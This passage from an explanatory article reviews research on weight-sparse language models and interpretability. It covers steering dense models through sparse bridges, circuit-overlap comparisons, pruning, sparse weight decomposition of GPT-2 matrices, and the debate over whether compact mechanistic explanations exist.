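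This approximation leaves out runs that place one sparse attention layer between dense layers, which would test whether it does the same job as its dense counterpart. Those runs need two switches. With only one, the remaining sparse layers can compensate for one another's differences from the dense model. The matching loss limits this by training the two streams to agree at every bridge, but it compares them only in normal runs, where no earlier translation has introduced errors.

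### Steering the dense model

Gao and colleagues used the bridges to convert a change in one channel of the sparse model into a change in the dense model. They pruned the sparse model for a task, then chose a channel that mattered when ablated and seemed to represent something recognisable.

Suppose the channel is 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote, and its row in the decoder is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). To make a double quote look like a single quote, the channel has to change by −2, which changes the dense stream by (−0.6, 0.4, −0.2) at full steering strength and by half as much at a strength of 0.5. The researchers calculate this change separately for every token. They also rescale the decoder, because the bridges are trained on the stream before normalization and the intervention happens after it.

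The first experiment used the quote-closing task. The four-layer sparse model had a circuit much like the one in the larger model, with a channel for the quote type at the input to its last attention layer. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered it towards the single-quote value. The model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second experiment, the model had to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A second sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. On code ending in `return True`, steering towards the channel's `while True` value made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of how the dense model represents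 the type of line.

### Shared representations and shared circuits

These results are good evidence that the dense model represents the quote type in a direction that the bridge can identify, but they don't show that it uses the sparse model's circuit. The dense model might use ten attention heads where the sparse model uses one, and some of them might locate the opening quote by detecting a parenthesis. Even then, changing the quote type stored at that token would change the answer.

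The training also makes successful steering likely. When the sparse model starts a run and the dense model finishes it, the dense model will close strings correctly only if the decoder expresses the quote type in a form the dense model can use. A useful comparison would be to steer with the average difference between the dense model's activations on single-quoted and double-quoted prompts. If that worked equally well, the sparse model would have added little to the intervention.

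Both reported experiments change a single channel and measure the answer. A test of the circuit would instead use its connections to predict a new result. In the original string circuit, one channel determines which position the attention head reads from, and another determines what it copies. If the bridged models share this division, translating a change in the first channel to the dense model should move its attention away from the opening quote without changing the quote type stored there.

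Even a successful test would apply only to a sparse model trained to imitate that dense model. It would not show that sparse models trained on their own, including those with the three circuits that were read by hand, work the same way.

### Similar losses, different parts

Gao and colleagues also give evidence that applies to separately trained models. The tokens that a sparse model predicts poorly are largely the ones that a dense model predicts poorly. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts.

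This shows that sparse training doesn't produce an unusual pattern of errors, but most of the correlation could come from the text. A new variable name is hard for any model to guess, and the colon after `else` is easy. Two models that close strings correctly by different methods would also have similar losses on the closing quotes. The long-list attack that transfers to dense models is more specific evidence, because it exploits an error predicted from the sparse circuit.

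Direct comparisons of circuits have found less agreement. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* trained dense and sparse versions of one architecture to predict the next step of short logical proofs. It grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each model. The overlap (shared groups divided by all groups on either list) between the dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above chance.

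The overlap between the most important attention heads initially seemed much higher, at 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke ties by taking heads in numerical order in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to about 0.03.

Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, since two models can carry out the same step with different heads or in different layers. In the study's illustrated examples, both models use attention to select a few value channels and write them to the residual stream, and later MLPs raise the score of the right answer. But many different circuits would fit such a general outline.

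A sparse model may not have one circuit per task to compare with a dense model's. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined models that OpenAI released, including one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. In both the sparse models and the dense one, the circuits for differently worded versions of the same task overlapped little.

### Making a trained model sparse

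Researchers can also start with the dense model they want to explain, but deleting some of its weights (pruning) may not make its circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned two trained vision transformers and found that their weights became more modular but their circuits did not become simpler. The study suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that was organised without that constraint. The study did not test this explanation by training the same architecture with sparse weights from scratch.

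*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* shows that further training can reorganise a model's computation. It adds a gate to every attention connection between two tokens and trains the model to close as many gates as possible. The pressure to close gates increases while the model's loss is below a target and decreases when the loss is above it. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

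Circuits in the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. But on two standard tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the retrained GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. For attention edges, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers did not aim to preserve the original circuits, so an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original. But if the retrained model performs equally well, people could use it instead of the original, and the explanation would describe the model in use.

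### Splitting a dense matrix into sparse factors

Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, stays closer to the original model. To split a weight matrix W into the sparse factors A and B, whose matching columns and rows form its units, it minimises

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over inputs h that the matrix receives on sample text, with a fixed number of nonzero entries in A and B. An algorithm improves one factor while holding the other fixed, keeps its largest entries, and then does the same for the other factor.

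Another version uses no text and makes AB as close as possible to W itself. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, its relative matrix error was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that uses text. But the model predicted text less well with this version, because some of the factors' connections were used for inputs that rarely occur.

Yan and colleagues first tested the method on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. They compared it with transcoders and with a modified form of the parameter decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues developed. All the replacements changed the model's loss by similar amounts:

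| Replacement | Text used | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors with half as many nonzero entries as W | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder with 3,072 features | 2.0 million tokens | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder with 12,288 features | 2.0 million tokens | 0.0010 |
| Parameter decomposition | 4.2 million tokens | 0.0009 |

They then ranked each method's units by their estimated effect on four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun or choosing a year that comes after one already mentioned. On all four tasks, the sparse factors reached the same sufficiency and necessity scores with fewer connections, when tested on new prompts with mean ablation.

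Part of the factors' advantage comes from counting connections instead of units. In a separate test that set the units outside the circuit to zero, a sparser version of the factors needed 12,303 connections to retain full performance on the year task, while the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, and the transcoder's circuit had 48 features. The sparser factors average 768 connections per unit, so their circuit would contain about 16 units of average size. By this estimate, the transcoder's circuit has 15 times as many connections but only about three times as many units. The sparser factors also raised the loss by 0.0083, much more than the transcoder did.

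Two controls help explain the result. Exact factorisations of the same matrix into factors with no zeros needed more connections than the sparse factors did, so splitting the matrix isn't enough without sparsity. When the methods replaced a whole MLP, which is what transcoders are designed for, the results were mixed, and the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons.

### Replacing every matrix

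Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90, because the errors accumulated. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero entries on 16.4 million tokens without adding connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, but needed 2.9 billion tokens. The 16.4 million figure excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2.

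The sparse model was also a poor substitute for Gao and colleagues' models. About 68% of its weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in their sparsest models. Its activations were not sparse, and its training was only a little over half finished. On two of the four tasks, removing its circuits did little or no damage. One of those tasks requires copying a person's name from earlier in the sentence, which relies on attention, but its circuits could include only MLP channels.

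Sparse factors have an advantage over transcoders in faithfulness because they replace only one linear map and leave the model's nonlinearities in place. If their product AB gives nearly the right output for inputs in many independent directions, it also responds nearly correctly to changes in those directions.

The division into units is less certain, because many pairs of factors have almost the same product. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units could depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of connections allowed. Their ablations also use fixed values, so they could miss parts that cancel each other, as in the earlier example of a misleading pronoun circuit.

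The units are also much less sparse than OpenAI's circuits, which are easy to draw because they have so few connections. With half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the units average 1,536 connections each, whereas OpenAI describes neurons with a few dozen. Yan and colleagues looked at six highly ranked units from the year task and found that four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements. This suggests some units can be interpreted, but six is a small sample, and a language model wrote the labels.

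### Two routes to large models

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to learn about the most capable models without making them sparse.

The first route is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If sparse and dense models share recurring circuit patterns, researchers could learn the patterns in the sparse models and then look for them in larger dense ones. In their announcement, Gao and colleagues say that fully interpreting a model at GPT-3's level could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. This route requires much larger sparse models, and it depends on the shared patterns, for which there is still little evidence.

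The second route is to explain only one important behaviour of the dense model, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Researchers would train a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to that behaviour. This model would need far less capacity than one that imitated everything the dense model does. Gao and colleagues suggest that the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

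A narrow set of texts also makes it easier for the sparse model to learn a shortcut. If every deceptive example in the training data involved money, a sparse model could match the dense model by detecting money. Its circuit would be small and accurate on similar text, but would fail on other kinds of deception. Researchers would have to test it on deliberately different examples, but it is hard to know which examples of deception are missing.

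In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that mechanistic interpretability has failed to give insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort because it rests on a flawed assumption. As Yan and colleagues describe the worry, a large nonlinear model may have no mechanistic account compact enough for people to understand, in which case better tools for finding circuits would not help. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour a top-down approach, and Yan and colleagues recommend using sparse factors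 alongside studies of behaviour and of the model's overall representations.

The article appeared six months before the work on weight-sparse models. The claim that the field has produced no insight is now harder to defend, since researchers used the bracket circuit to predict errors that they then observed. But that circuit performs a simple task in a small model, so it doesn't answer the objection about complex behaviour. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even if simple descriptions are possible, they expect the circuits to be extremely large and think that people may need AI systems to understand them.

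Defenders of interpretability reply that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists have not been discouraged even though biology is harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the premise that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

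Unlike biologists, researchers who study networks can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which is a good reason to expect progress. But full access doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A table of a billion random numbers can also be inspected in full, and no description of it is much shorter than the table. Trained networks must contain some regularities, because they generalise to new text. The dispute is over how much of a complex behaviour those regularities explain, and how much depends on a vast number of small details.

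The second route is less exposed to this objection, because a model without a short complete description could still have a useful description of one behaviour. The first route depends on how quickly explanations grow as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that circuits shrink when a sparse model gets wider, but they measured this on the same 20 simple tasks. Measuring how circuit size grows with task difficulty would be a more direct test.
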